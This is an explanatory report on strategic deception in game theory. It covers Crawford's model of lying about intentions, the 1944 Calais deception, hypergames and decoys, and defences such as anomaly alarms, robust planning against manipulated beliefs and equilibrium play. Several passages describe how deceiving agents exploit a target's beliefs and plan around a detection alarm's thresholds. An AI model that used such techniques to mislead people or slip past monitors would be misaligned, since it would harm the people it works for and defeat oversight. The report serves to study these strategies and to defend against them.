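While the seller lies about a fact, an attacker may lie about its plans, as the Allies did in 1944 when they threatened Calais and landed in Normandy. Crawford (2003) starts from this example in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* and asks how such lies can work when sending a message doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff. In slides on an earlier version, Crawford (2001) noted that standard game theory has trouble explaining lies to enemies because it assumes rational expectations, meaning that players aren't systematically wrong about each other.

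An example with made-up payoffs shows the difficulty. A defender can guard either Calais or Normandy, but not both. If the attacker lands at the unguarded place, it gains 2 at Calais or 1 in Normandy, and the defender loses the same amount. If it lands at the guarded place, it gains 0. In equilibrium the attacker goes to Calais one-third of the time, the defender guards Calais two-thirds of the time, and the attacker gains 2/3 on average.

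Suppose the attacker first announces a landing place. If the defender believed the announcement, the attacker would always go to the other place. A defender who understood this would guard the unnamed place, and the attacker would then do better to tell the truth. In the only stable result, a rational defender learns nothing from the announcement and the attacker still averages 2/3. The defender will sometimes guard the wrong place, but no announcement can make this happen more often.

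Crawford explains deception by allowing for players who reason less thoroughly. Suppose a share m of defenders believe whatever they hear, the rest are rational, and the attacker can't tell which kind it is facing. The attacker says it will attack Normandy, and the believers go there to defend it.

If m is below one-third, the rational defenders can compensate for the believers by guarding Calais more often. The attacker still goes to Calais only one-third of the time. Every defender, including the believers, loses 2/3 on average, because the rational defenders leave the attacker nothing to gain by exploiting the believers.

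If m, the share of believers, is above one-third, the rational defenders can't make up for the believers even by guarding Calais every time. The attacker always says "Normandy" and goes to Calais. The rational defenders are guarding Calais and lose nothing, while each believer loses 2. With m at 0.6, the attacker averages 1.2. In some equilibria of Crawford's model, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves, while in others their strategies protect everyone.

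This attacker feints at the less valuable target, whereas the Allies feinted at the more valuable one. The Allies' choice can make sense if some attackers are unsophisticated too. Suppose 80 per cent of attackers who say "Calais" really go there, because they expect nobody to believe them. A rational defender who hears "Calais" should then guard Calais, because leaving it open would lose 1.6 on average, compared with only 0.2 for Normandy. The believers guard Calais as well. A rational attacker can therefore say "Calais", land in Normandy unopposed and get 1 every time. This is better than the earlier plan as long as fewer than half of the defenders are believers. The rational defender loses but has made no mistake, because it knew there was a 20 per cent chance of a landing in Normandy and guarding Calais was still the better choice.

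People lie about their intentions even in games where honesty can raise their score. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had people play a game with 24 actions arranged in a circle, in which a player scores by choosing the action one step ahead of the other player's. One player first signals which action they will choose. Players who kept to their signals finished faster and scored more, but participants lied most of the time. They usually reasoned no further than second-order theory of mind, which corresponds to third-order estimates.

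### Calais, 1944

Crawford's attacker has to know how likely the defender is to believe an announcement. The Allied planners had unusually good evidence about this, because they could read many of the enemy's messages.

The Allies' plan, code-named Fortitude South, had to hide the landing site and convince the Germans that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans had to keep believing this even after the landings in Normandy, so that the army guarding Calais would stay there. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England, named General Patton as its commander, and gave it dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic. German spies who secretly worked for Britain sent back reports about it.

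British codebreakers were reading the German secret service's messages. Michael Howard's official history, *Strategic Deception in the Second World War* (1990), describes how this let the planners follow how the Germans received the double agents' reports. In late May 1944, Hitler told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that he expected diversionary landings in several places, including Normandy, and then the main attack across the Strait of Dover. Oshima reported the conversation to Tokyo in a cipher that the Americans could read.

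A deceiver normally has to infer what the target believes from what the target does. The Allies learned where Hitler expected the attack, a second-order estimate, almost directly from Oshima's report. The secret service's messages helped them with the third-order estimate of whether the Germans suspected that their spies were lying.

On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, a double agent whom the British called Garbo told the Germans that the landings were a diversion. Most of the German army near Calais stayed there for weeks. The planners had chosen a falsehood that the Germans were already inclined to believe, because Calais was the shortest crossing and they had reason to expect an attack there. This also makes it hard to say how much the deception did to keep the army in place.

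### Players who see different games

Crawford's defenders know that the attacker could land in either place, but a target can be more vulnerable if it doesn't know that an option exists. Suppose Ann plays rock-paper-scissors with Bob, who has never heard of scissors. In the game he knows, paper beats rock and draws with paper, so he plays paper and thinks he can't lose. Ann plays scissors and wins. However carefully Bob reasons about what Ann thinks, he won't anticipate this, because he doesn't know that scissors is an option.

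Hypergames can represent this, because they give each player its own version of the game. In a first-level hypergame, the players' versions differ but nobody realises it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that another's version differs. Ann's game with Bob is second-level, because she has a second-order estimate of which game he thinks he is playing. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a similar example and compares it to a classic hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940.

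Harsanyi's types can also represent Bob's uncertainty, but only about possibilities he has thought of. He could give a 10 per cent probability to a type of Ann who knows about scissors only if he knew about scissors himself.

Hypergames suit the study of decoys, such as the fake computers that a network's defenders set up to attract intruders. *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which a deceiver and an adversary move a piece between eight points, numbered 0 to 7. The deceiver chooses the next move at some points, and the adversary chooses at the others. The deceiver wins if the piece reaches point 5. The adversary wants to stop the deceiver from winning but thinks the deceiver's goal is point 2.

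At point 4, the adversary can move the piece to 3 or 5. If it knew the real goal, it would always choose 3, and the piece would never reach 5. But the adversary believes it would lose if the deceiver then moved from 3 to 2, so it moves the piece to 5 and loses. The deceiver could already force a win from points 5, 6 and 7, and the adversary's mistake lets the deceiver win from 4 as well.

The deceiver gains more if the adversary chooses at random among moves that look safe to it. At point 1, moving to 0 and moving to 4 both look safe. Sooner or later the adversary will choose 4, so the deceiver is also certain to win from points 0 and 1.

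Until the deceiver is sure to win, it must make only moves that would be sensible in the adversary's version of the game, so that the adversary doesn't notice its mistake. If the piece were at 3 and the deceiver moved it to 4 instead of 2, the adversary would see that 2 can't be the goal. The deceiver needs its second-order estimate both to find the winning moves and to keep the mistake hidden.

A player who hides an available action must decide when to use it, because using it may reveal the secret. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study this decision in a simple football game on a grid, where one player can pass through a cell that the other believes is a wall. The player with the hidden move begins by playing as the opponent expects, then switches once to the strategy that is best with that move.

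Shi and colleagues measure the value of deception as how much more the player gets than he would if his opponent knew about the move. This gain ranged from 0 to about 72 on a 100-point scale, depending on the starting position, and was higher when the opponent started with the ball. In one position, the opponent has the ball and thinks moving left is certain to win, but the player comes through what the opponent believes is a wall and has an even chance of taking the ball.

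The opponent may become suspicious before this happens, because the player's moves change as soon as he switches strategy. In the model, the opponent keeps a running score of how much better a switch would explain the recent moves than the expected strategy does, and notices the change only once the score passes a threshold. A player who allowed for this delay did up to 47 points better than one who assumed that the opponent would notice at once. But he didn't need to know the threshold exactly, since misjudging it made him do less than 4 points worse in the cases tested.

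The opponent in this calculation knows what the switched strategy looks like, which a real opponent would not, so the true value of hiding the move could be higher. But Shi and colleagues, like Kulkarni and colleagues, assume that the deceiver knows exactly which game the target believes it is playing, whereas the Allies had to break ciphers to get even close to that knowledge.

Many hypergame models have not been tested in realistic settings. In a literature search updated in April 2026, Trencsenyi and colleagues found 49 studies that use hypergames to guide agents' decisions, with more in cybersecurity than in any other field. Nearly half were theoretical and had no working implementation. Fifteen were practical, a category that includes tests in realistic simulations, and nine of these used a simplified form of the theory. They also found no general language for describing hypergames to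 software agents. About a quarter of the studies come from one network of co-authors, who also produced the decoy and football examples.

### Does reasoning about beliefs cause deception?

Agents need higher-order estimates to plan a deception, but being able to form them doesn't mean that agents will deceive, or that such reasoning evolved because of deception. Researchers have used models of evolving populations to study whether deception caused it to evolve.

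*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), by Sarkadi, simulates societies of deceivers and investigators who reason at different depths. Investigators must reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. This produces a cycle in which each side's advantage lasts until the other reasons more deeply. The benefit of deeper reasoning differs between the two sides, and population size and how agents learn from one another also affect which strategies win. Depth gives a similar advantage in the ultimatum game that Alon and colleagues study, because shallower players can't correctly infer a deeper player's intentions.

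*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), by the economists Heller and Mohlin, models a population in which greater cognitive ability reduces an individual's payoff but lets them deceive less able opponents in some encounters. The model assumes that a successful deceiver knows the deception has worked, and that the victim can't use Bayesian reasoning to see through it. Even so, in most games, every stable state has everyone at the lowest cognitive level, playing the same efficient strategy. For such a state to last, a newcomer able to deceive must gain less from deception than they lose by having the extra ability.

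The two results are compatible because Heller and Mohlin describe the states in which a population could settle, and a population in an arms race may never reach one. Much also depends on the resources that deeper reasoning uses, because an arms race is harder to sustain when each step uses a lot. Neither model can show that reasoning about beliefs makes real agents deceive, but experiments with children give more direct evidence.

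Three-year-olds usually fail false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test, and many are also poor liars. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, tested whether children lie poorly because they don't yet understand false beliefs. They selected children who didn't lie in a hiding game, even though they could win it by misleading an adult about where they had put a treat. The researchers taught some of the children about mental states, including the idea that a person can believe something false, and taught the others about physical concepts. The children who had learned about beliefs began to lie consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The others lied significantly less.

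The researchers taught the two groups different things, so the result is evidence that the training caused the children to lie. But lying was the way to win the game, so the experiment shows only that the training made children able to lie when a game rewards it, not that they became less honest in general. The link looks weaker outside such experiments. Lee and Imuta (2021) combined the results of many studies of children and found a small positive correlation between theory of mind and lying.

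Deeper reasoning about beliefs seems to help children keep a lie going. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) left children aged 6 to 11 alone with the answer to a trivia question and asked them not to look. About half looked, and most of those denied it. When the experimenter asked further questions, many children gave themselves away, for instance by showing that they knew the answer. Those who did better on tests of what psychologists call second-order beliefs (third-order estimates in this report) kept their stories more consistent. Keeping a story consistent requires a child to work out what the experimenter thinks somebody who hadn't looked would know.

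## How can the target of a deception protect itself?

The used-car buyer can protect herself by asking what the seller wants her to believe. If he would say the car was regularly serviced whether or not it was, his claim is no evidence about the engine, and she can ignore it. If she doesn't understand the seller well enough to judge this, she can still watch for odd behaviour, plan for the possibility that he is misleading her, or pay a mechanic to look at the engine.

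### Reasoning one level deeper

To detect a deception, the target needs to estimate what the deceiver thinks the target believes. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) cites Isaac and Bridewell for the view that a machine needs to infer others' mental states both to deceive and to detect deception. *AVCORP* (2026) warns that this leads to escalation, as in Sarkadi's simulated arms race.

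*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which deeper reasoning works. Two players, Row and Column, play 12 rounds of one of two equally likely games, and Column never knows which. The table shows Row's payoffs, and Column's are the negatives of these. The players see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
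| Game 1, Row plays top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Row plays bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Row plays top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Row plays bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose Row knows that it is playing game 1. If it treats Column's moves as random, it prefers top, which is worth 2 on average, to bottom, which is worth 2/3. In game 2 it would prefer bottom. A Column with first-order estimates can therefore work out from Row's moves which game they are playing and choose the column where it loses nothing, which is middle in game 1 and left in game 2.

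A Row with second-order estimates can exploit this by starting with bottom in game 1. Column concludes that this is game 2, plays left and loses 4. In the simulations, the gap between their payoffs averaged 7 points out of a possible 8. But a Column with third-order estimates expects the bluff, so it plays right and gains 2 each round.

Row now can't understand what is happening. All its models of Column have only first-order estimates, so it attributes Column's strange choices to random error. If Row had a model of a third-order Column, Row would have fourth-order estimates, and a fifth-order Column could outwit it in the same way. Row can never catch up by adding higher-order models, because to model an opponent that models Row correctly, Row's model would have to contain all of Row's own reasoning, including the model itself.

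This limit applies to agents that build their models level by level. Harsanyi's types have no top level, so players who use them can understand each other's strategies completely. Even complete understanding doesn't always protect the target. Alon and colleagues define deception as requiring the deceiver to reason more deeply than its target, but in the two-route game the guard misleads a mover that understands the guard's strategy exactly.

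In a 2023 study by Piazza and co-authors, learning agents communicate and use theory of mind to defend themselves against deception. The targets could, within limits, tell deceptive from honest behaviour. Deceivers still did well against targets that played a fixed strategy, learned in a biased way or acted irrationally. Even a target that reasons deeply enough may therefore have habits that a deceiver can exploit.

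### Noticing that something is wrong

A target that can't understand a deception may still notice that its opponent isn't behaving as expected. Alon and colleagues give the example of a parasite that gets into an ant colony by looking like an ant. The guards can't recognize the impostor by its appearance, but they could notice that it eats and never works.

The main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

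The receiver has only first-order estimates and thinks the sender must be one of three types. The first makes random offers. The other two care about money but don't think about the receiver. One of them insists on keeping at least 0.1, the other at least 0.5. Both start with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses, up to their limit, so the receiver should refuse their low offers. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

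The real sender has second-order estimates and knows all this. It opens with a fairly generous offer that the money-minded senders the receiver knows about would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is acting at random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because it thinks refusing would be pointless. A sender that insists on at least 0.1 keeps 40 per cent more than the receiver expects, and one that insists on at least 0.5 keeps 70 per cent more.

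The trick works because the receiver updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, which only compares the types on the receiver's list and can't show that the true type is missing. A random sender is exactly as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 in a row as any other particular sequence of twelve, so no run of low offers can rule out a random sender.

Alon and colleagues therefore add two tests. For each type on the list, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and compares them with the offers it has seen.

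- **Pattern of offers.** The receiver compresses each sequence with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real one shrinks much more or much less than most of the simulated ones, it fails.
- **Total reward.** The receiver compares its earnings so far with what it earned in the simulations. If they are unusually low or unusually high, the type fails.

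If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, the receiver knows that it is facing a sender it has no model of, and it refuses every further offer. This punishes the sender but also leaves the receiver with nothing.

The reward test limits how little the sender can give the receiver. If the receiver accepted every offer from a random sender, its total over 12 rounds would average 6 and fall between about 4.6 and 7.4 in 80 per cent of games. In the study, a deceived receiver gets about 0.1 a round, or 1.2 in total. To pass a test that accepts the middle 80 per cent of totals, the sender would have to give about 4.6, nearly four times as much.

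The study allows for a deceiver that has learned the alarm's limits, because its sender knows exactly how the alarm works and plans around it. With the alarm in place, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay more. In one pair of example games, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. Once staying within the limits was no longer profitable, senders set off the alarm and the trading stopped. In an earlier version of the paper, Alon and colleagues acknowledged that a deeper opponent can manipulate the alarm too, although it has less freedom to exploit the receiver than before.

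The sender's ability to simulate the receiver also makes the threat work, because the sender can predict that the receiver will refuse everything, even when refusing hurts the receiver too. A sender that couldn't predict this would trigger the punishment, and both would lose.

A smaller gap between the players doesn't always mean the receiver is better off. Against the sender that insists on at least 0.1, the best settings of the two tests doubled the receiver's average from 0.1 to 0.2 a round, but some settings cut it by more than half. The sender that insists on at least 0.5 usually set off the alarm early, and the receiver then earned less than if it had let itself be fooled. The receiver did better only when both tests were at their most lenient. The paper is inconsistent about which settings of the reward test are lenient, so its results are a poor guide to how strict that test should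 be.

The alarm did better in the game with rows and columns, where it protected Row, the player whose bluff had backfired. Because the payoffs are hidden until the end, Row could test only Column's moves. Row noticed that no first-order Column would play this way and switched to the row with the best guaranteed value. In game 1 this is top, the row an honest player would choose. Column's best reply is middle, so both players get 0 and Column loses its advantage.

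Instead of punishing the opponent or playing safe, a target could respond to the alarm by reasoning more deeply or by trying to learn how to play against the new opponent. Alon and colleagues point out that deeper reasoning could turn into a resource-intensive arms race, and that a clever opponent could also manipulate the learning.

### The cost of false alarms

The alarm often goes off for senders that really are random, and Alon and colleagues call their own mechanism overly aggressive. If the reward test accepts only the middle 80 per cent of simulated totals, about 20 per cent of honest random senders will fail any one check. If it accepts only the middle 40 per cent, about 60 per cent will fail. The errors accumulate because the receiver repeats the check every round, runs the pattern test as well, and never reinstates a type that it has ruled out. In the study, the chance of a false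 alarm was below 0.5 at the most lenient settings and close to 1 at the strictest.

Even at lenient settings, false alarms reduced the receiver's average against a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4. Against the deceiver that insists on at least 0.1, the alarm raised the receiver's average by at most about 0.1 a round. On these figures, a receiver that might meet either should use the alarm only if it expects to meet this deceiver at least as often as a random sender. If punishing earned the receiver a reputation that kept deceivers away, the alarm could be worth using even when they are less common.

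Innocent behaviour can look odd because the other agent made a mistake, or because the target started with the wrong idea of what such agents usually do. A partner that is more generous than expected can also set off this alarm, because the reward test has an upper limit. The list of types is also narrow, since each agent models only opponents exactly one level below it. An opponent two levels below could look odd even though the agent is capable of modelling it.

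*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) interprets the same kind of mismatch in the opposite way. It proposes having AI agents predict what other agents will do, and treating a gap between prediction and behaviour as a sign that the predicting agent has a poor model of the others. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right. Alon and colleagues suggest that an alarm that reacts too readily to such gaps could help explain paranoia in people, who might become suspicious even without reasoning excessively about other people's minds.

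They propose softening the response by replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence. If the players could communicate, the target could also give a warning before punishing anyone. The mechanism they tested includes neither change.

Another approach is to separate detecting deceivers from responding to them. *Playing Along* (2026) trains a defender that uses theory of mind to steer an attacker's beliefs. The defender treats everyone it talks to as hostile, so a separate classifier would have to detect attackers and switch it on. Honest users would still suffer from the classifier's false alarms. The defender was also trained against a fixed attacker model, so the study doesn't show how well it would work against attackers that learn from its behaviour.

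### Planning for manipulated beliefs

An alarm goes off only after a deceiver has done something unusual, but a target can also prepare in advance by treating its own beliefs as something an opponent may try to manipulate. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that have to move safely among people.

In the main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction across the road, while a rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. The car watches the person and updates the probability it assigns to each type.

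A car that acts on the most likely type alone will crash if it is wrong. If it guards against both types all the time, it may never find a safe gap. Hu and colleagues instead let the car plan with the knowledge that it will learn more as it drives. They describe the situation by an *augmented state*, which combines the physical positions and speeds, x, with the car's current beliefs, b. Every action by the other person changes both. Leaving out random disturbances, the value of a state is

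V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max_u min_o V(x′, b′) } }

Here g(x) is negative if the car has crashed or left the road, and ℓ(x) is zero or more once it has reached its goal. The car chooses u to maximize the value V, and the other person chooses o to minimize it. Their choices lead to the next positions x′ and beliefs b′. If V is zero or more, the car has a strategy that is certain to reach the goal safely.

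The guarantee holds only if the other person's action at each step fits a type to which the car currently assigns at least some minimum probability, such as 20 per cent. The person can still hide their type and exploit the car's confusion later, but they can act like a Segway rider only if the car already thinks they might be one.

The car plans for the worst case, in which the person knows the car's beliefs and how each action will change them, so it doesn't have to estimate how deeply the person reasons or what they know. In one simulation, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and like a Segway rider. The car steered left, which drew the person in the direction a Segway couldn't go. This revealed that the person was a pedestrian, who couldn't rush back at 8 metres per second, so the car passed on the other side.

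Hu and colleagues compared their method with three others. One acts on the most likely type, one permanently discards types that become unlikely, and one always guards against every type. Each figure below is the percentage of 1,000 simulated trials in which the car crashed or left the road. In the larger version, the car also has to work out where the person is going.

| Version and behaviour of the person | Most likely type | Discards unlikely types | Guards against all types | Deception Game |
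|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, keeps to the restriction | 11 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, breaks it | 16.4 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Large, hostile, keeps to it | 40.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Large, hostile, free to break it | 62.5 | 51.3 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| Large, walking to a goal with some error | 10.3 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

In the small version, when the person kept to the restriction, the Deception Game car took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the fully cautious car, which guarded against everything, and 4.5 for the reckless one. In the large version, the fully cautious car failed outright or didn't finish within 10 seconds in more than half of the trials, even when the person wasn't hostile. The Deception Game car did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

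The fourth row of the table shows the method's weakness. A hostile person who is free to act like a type that the Deception Game car has stopped guarding against makes it fail 36 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the fully cautious car. The minimum probability therefore has the same problem as the limits of an alarm, because a deceiver that knows the minimum can try to get below it. If the designer lowers the minimum to zero, the car guards against everything again and often gets stuck. Yet 64 per cent of the Deception Game cars reached their goal in these trials, compared with only 16 per cent of the fully cautious ones.

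The car can also resume guarding against a type it has dropped. In one trial, the car began 92 per cent sure that the person wouldn't cross the road, and gave each of the other possible goals 1 per cent, below the minimum for guarding against it. As the person moved, some of those goals became likely and the car avoided a collision. The car that acted on the most likely type and the one that had discarded the others both crashed.

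Hu and colleagues also tried their method with a neural network that predicts how other cars will move. Small deviations by a hostile driver could quickly change the predictions, and a car that only replanned after each new prediction crashed in every test. These tests covered a single intersection. As in the larger crossing game, the exact calculation was too big, so the car learned an approximate strategy with no safety guarantee.

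### Decoys and stealth

*Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making* (McEneaney and Singh, 2007) makes an earlier comparison, for a target that can't trust its sensors. It simulates a game in which Red sends four ground vehicles along two roads to capture a valuable asset. Blue tries to stop them with two armed drones, which need at least two time steps to switch roads. Red can hide vehicles on one road and use decoys on the other. Blue loses 1 point for each ground vehicle that survives and 20 points if Red captures the asset.

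The simplest controller for Blue finds the most likely position of Red's forces and acts as though it were certain. Red can easily exploit this with a decoy. A more cautious controller also considers how bad each possibility would be. It acts on the one with the highest score, where

score = log(probability) + κ × expected future cost

and κ sets how cautious Blue is. Suppose the sensors suggest an 80 per cent chance that the attack is coming from the left, where Blue expects to lose 2 points, and a 20 per cent chance that it is coming from the right, where Blue expects to lose 5. The scores are −0.22 + 2κ and −1.61 + 5κ. Blue prepares for an attack from the right once κ is above 0.46.

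McEneaney and Singh found that this controller did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6. As with the alarm, too much suspicion was worse than none. When κ was much higher, Blue ignored its sensors, always assumed the worst, and did worse than with the simplest controller.

Their third controller reasons about deception directly. What Blue should conclude from its sensors depends on which tricks Red has used, and Blue doesn't know which those are. It therefore works out what it should believe for each sequence of tricks Red might have used, and gives each belief a score for how bad that sequence is for Blue. It then chooses the action with the best worst case. This controller produced the best results of the three, and the cautious controller didn't match it at any setting of κ.

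The improvement requires a lot of computation. In the worst case, each step multiplies the work by the number of options open to Red, so three options would produce 59,049 sequences after ten steps. McEneaney and Singh suggest that the cautious controller may be more practical for larger problems. Their proof that the third controller gives the best guarantee also relies on an assumption that is hard to check in any particular case. The evidence for its advantage in practice comes from one small game, although they simulated it 8,000 times at each setting.

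### Evidence from outside

If the car buyer can have a mechanic inspect the engine, she doesn't have to outthink the seller. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) studies how much such evidence helps.

In terms of the car sale, the engine's condition is a number θ between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The seller knows θ and reports a number r. The buyer then settles on an estimate a. Her cost is (a − θ)², so she wants to be right. The seller's cost is

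(a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

He wants her to overestimate the engine by b, and k measures how much he loses by lying, for example through the risk of a penalty.

Even without a mechanic, the seller can't always fool the buyer. With b = 1/8 and k = 0.1, he exaggerates predictably. If the engine's condition is 0.09, he reports 0.5. The buyer knows his incentives, so when she hears 0.5 she concludes that the condition is 0.09. He has to lie anyway, because she would take an honest report of 0.09 to mean something even worse.

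The seller runs out of room when the true condition reaches about 0.31, because his report is then already 1. Sellers of better engines all report 1 too, and the buyer can no longer tell them apart by their numbers. Zhang and Zhu call this part of the range deceivable and the part below it undeceivable. The undeceivable part can extend at most to

1 − (b/k) × (1 − e^(−k/b))

Increasing the penalty for lying tenfold, to k = 1, raises this limit from 0.31 to 0.875. The limit never reaches 1, so the target can always be deceived over some range.

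In Zhang and Zhu's main example, the penalty for lying is very small (k = 1/64), and every seller reports an engine quality of 1. Sellers can still word the report in two ways, one for engines below 1/4 and one for those above. The buyer estimates the quality at 1/8 after the first wording and 5/8 after the second. Sellers choose the wording truthfully because a seller with a poor engine wants the buyer to overestimate it by only 1/8, so an estimate of 5/8 would be too high for him.

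The buyer now asks a mechanic whether the engine is in the upper or lower half of the range the seller indicated. The mechanic is right 90 per cent of the time, which cuts the buyer's expected cost from about 0.04 to 0.02. If the sellers behave as before, the same model gives the following costs for other levels of accuracy.

| How often the mechanic is right | Buyer takes the answer at face value | Buyer weighs it by Bayes' rule |
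|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| 75% | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Without a mechanic, her cost is 0.036, so a mechanic who is right less than 75 per cent of the time makes her worse off if she takes the answer at face value. If she weighs the answer properly, poor evidence can't hurt her on average, but it doesn't help much. The table leaves out the mechanic's fee, which is worth paying only if it is smaller than the saving.

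Inspection also harms honest dealings less than suspicion does. The receiver in the ultimatum game punished random senders for looking odd, but an honest seller with a good engine gains if the mechanic confirms his claim.

But the model assumes that the deceiver can't influence the evidence. If the seller recommends the mechanic, the buyer may learn nothing, however accurate the mechanic could be. The Germans had this problem in 1944, when the Allies arranged both the spies' reports and the radio traffic that seemed to confirm them.

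## When is it better not to estimate the other's beliefs at all?

Ann and Bob are playing matching pennies. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they differ. If Ann tosses her coin instead of choosing a side, she breaks even on average, whatever Bob does. She doesn't need to know what he believes about her, or even whether he is thinking about her.

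A strategy's *guaranteed value* is the least it earns on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to. A strategy that guarantees this amount is an equilibrium strategy, and even an opponent who knows it cannot exploit it. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this "perfect defence".

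But Ann gives up the chance to exploit any bias in Bob's play when she tosses her coin. Suppose Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If she always shows heads, she wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, which is a profit of 0.2 a round. But Bob may predict this and show tails every time, and then she loses 1 a round. Always showing heads is therefore better than tossing the coin only if she is more than five-sixths sure that Bob won't predict it. She would also need to watch him for about 100 rounds before she could be reasonably confident that he favours heads.

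### The guarantee in the two-route game

The mover in the two-route game can protect itself in the same way by entering an open short route 60 per cent of the time. It then averages 6 when the short route is safe and at worst −12 when it is hazardous, so it is guaranteed the equilibrium value of 2.4 on average, whatever the guard knows or thinks.

A mover with correct estimates of the guard's knowledge and beliefs can do better than this, and one with wrong estimates can do worse.

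| What the mover does at an open short route | Guard can't see the hazard | Guard thinks the mover can see it | Guard sees the hazard and knows the mover's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters 60% of the time | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Always enters, because it thinks the guard can't see | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always turns back, because it thinks the guard believes it informed | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |

Let c be the mover's probability that the guard can't see the hazard. Always entering then earns 4c + 0.8(1 − c), which is more than 2.4 when c is above one half. As with the false reputation discussed earlier, always turning back also needs better than even odds, in this case that the guard thinks the mover is informed. The mover should therefore keep to the 60 per cent rule unless it has decent evidence about the guard.

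A mover following the rule can even gain from a guard's mistake it doesn't know about. If a confused guard always blocks the short route when it is hazardous, the mover gets 6 in that case instead of −12, and its average rises from 2.4 to 6. Bob can't make a mistake like this in matching pennies, because every choice does equally well against a tossed coin.

### Poker without a psychological model

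Guaranteed-value play has had its best-known success in poker. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presents ReBeL, a program that beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. ReBeL works with *ranges*, which list the hands a player might hold and the probability of each. It has no model of an opponent's character or habits.

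Brown and colleagues explain the method with a simpler game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On his turn, Bob announces how likely he would be to take each action with each possible card. The referee then looks at Bob's card and chooses an action for him using the probabilities he announced for that card.

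Suppose Bob announces that he would always raise with an ace and would raise one time in four with any other card. If the referee then raises, the probability that Bob has an ace rises from 4/52, or 8 per cent, to 4/(4 + 12), or 25 per cent. Everyone heard the announcement, so everyone can do this sum and knows that the others can too. The 52 probabilities for Ann's card and the 52 for Bob's are therefore common knowledge, and together they form a *public belief*.

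The ordinary game, in which players see their own cards and announce nothing, is strategically identical to the version with announcements as long as both players' strategies are common knowledge. Players still need higher-order estimates; before she bluffs, for example, Ann needs to know what Bob thinks she might have. She can find this in the public belief, and because that belief is common knowledge, she doesn't have to build a model of Bob that contains a model of herself. ReBeL learns the value of each public belief by playing against itself, and during a game it searches a few moves ahead from the current public belief.

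Real opponents don't reveal their strategies, so ReBeL can't know the true probabilities when it plays against a person. It could calculate a perfect opponent's strategy and assume the person follows it, but that would be risky. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent, and every reply to that strategy averages 0 points. A tiny error in the calculated strategy can make paper look like the best reply, so the program plays it every time. An opponent who understood the program would choose scissors and win 2 points a round.

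ReBeL avoids this by slightly varying what it assumes about its opponent. Its search improves both players' strategies in many small steps. When it plays, it picks one of these steps at random and assumes that both players use the strategies from that step. Its play in a particular hand may be unbalanced, but its average play over these random picks is close to an equilibrium strategy.

Over 7,500 hands, ReBeL beat the professional poker player Dong Kim by an average of 0.165 big blinds a hand, with a standard deviation of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) Since an equilibrium strategy only breaks even against perfect play, most of this profit probably came from Kim's errors.

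### Exploiting an opponent within limits

An agent can also use a model of its opponent while limiting how much it could lose if the model is wrong. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested this in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often its opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It concludes that the opponent has departed from equilibrium only when the statistical evidence is strong.

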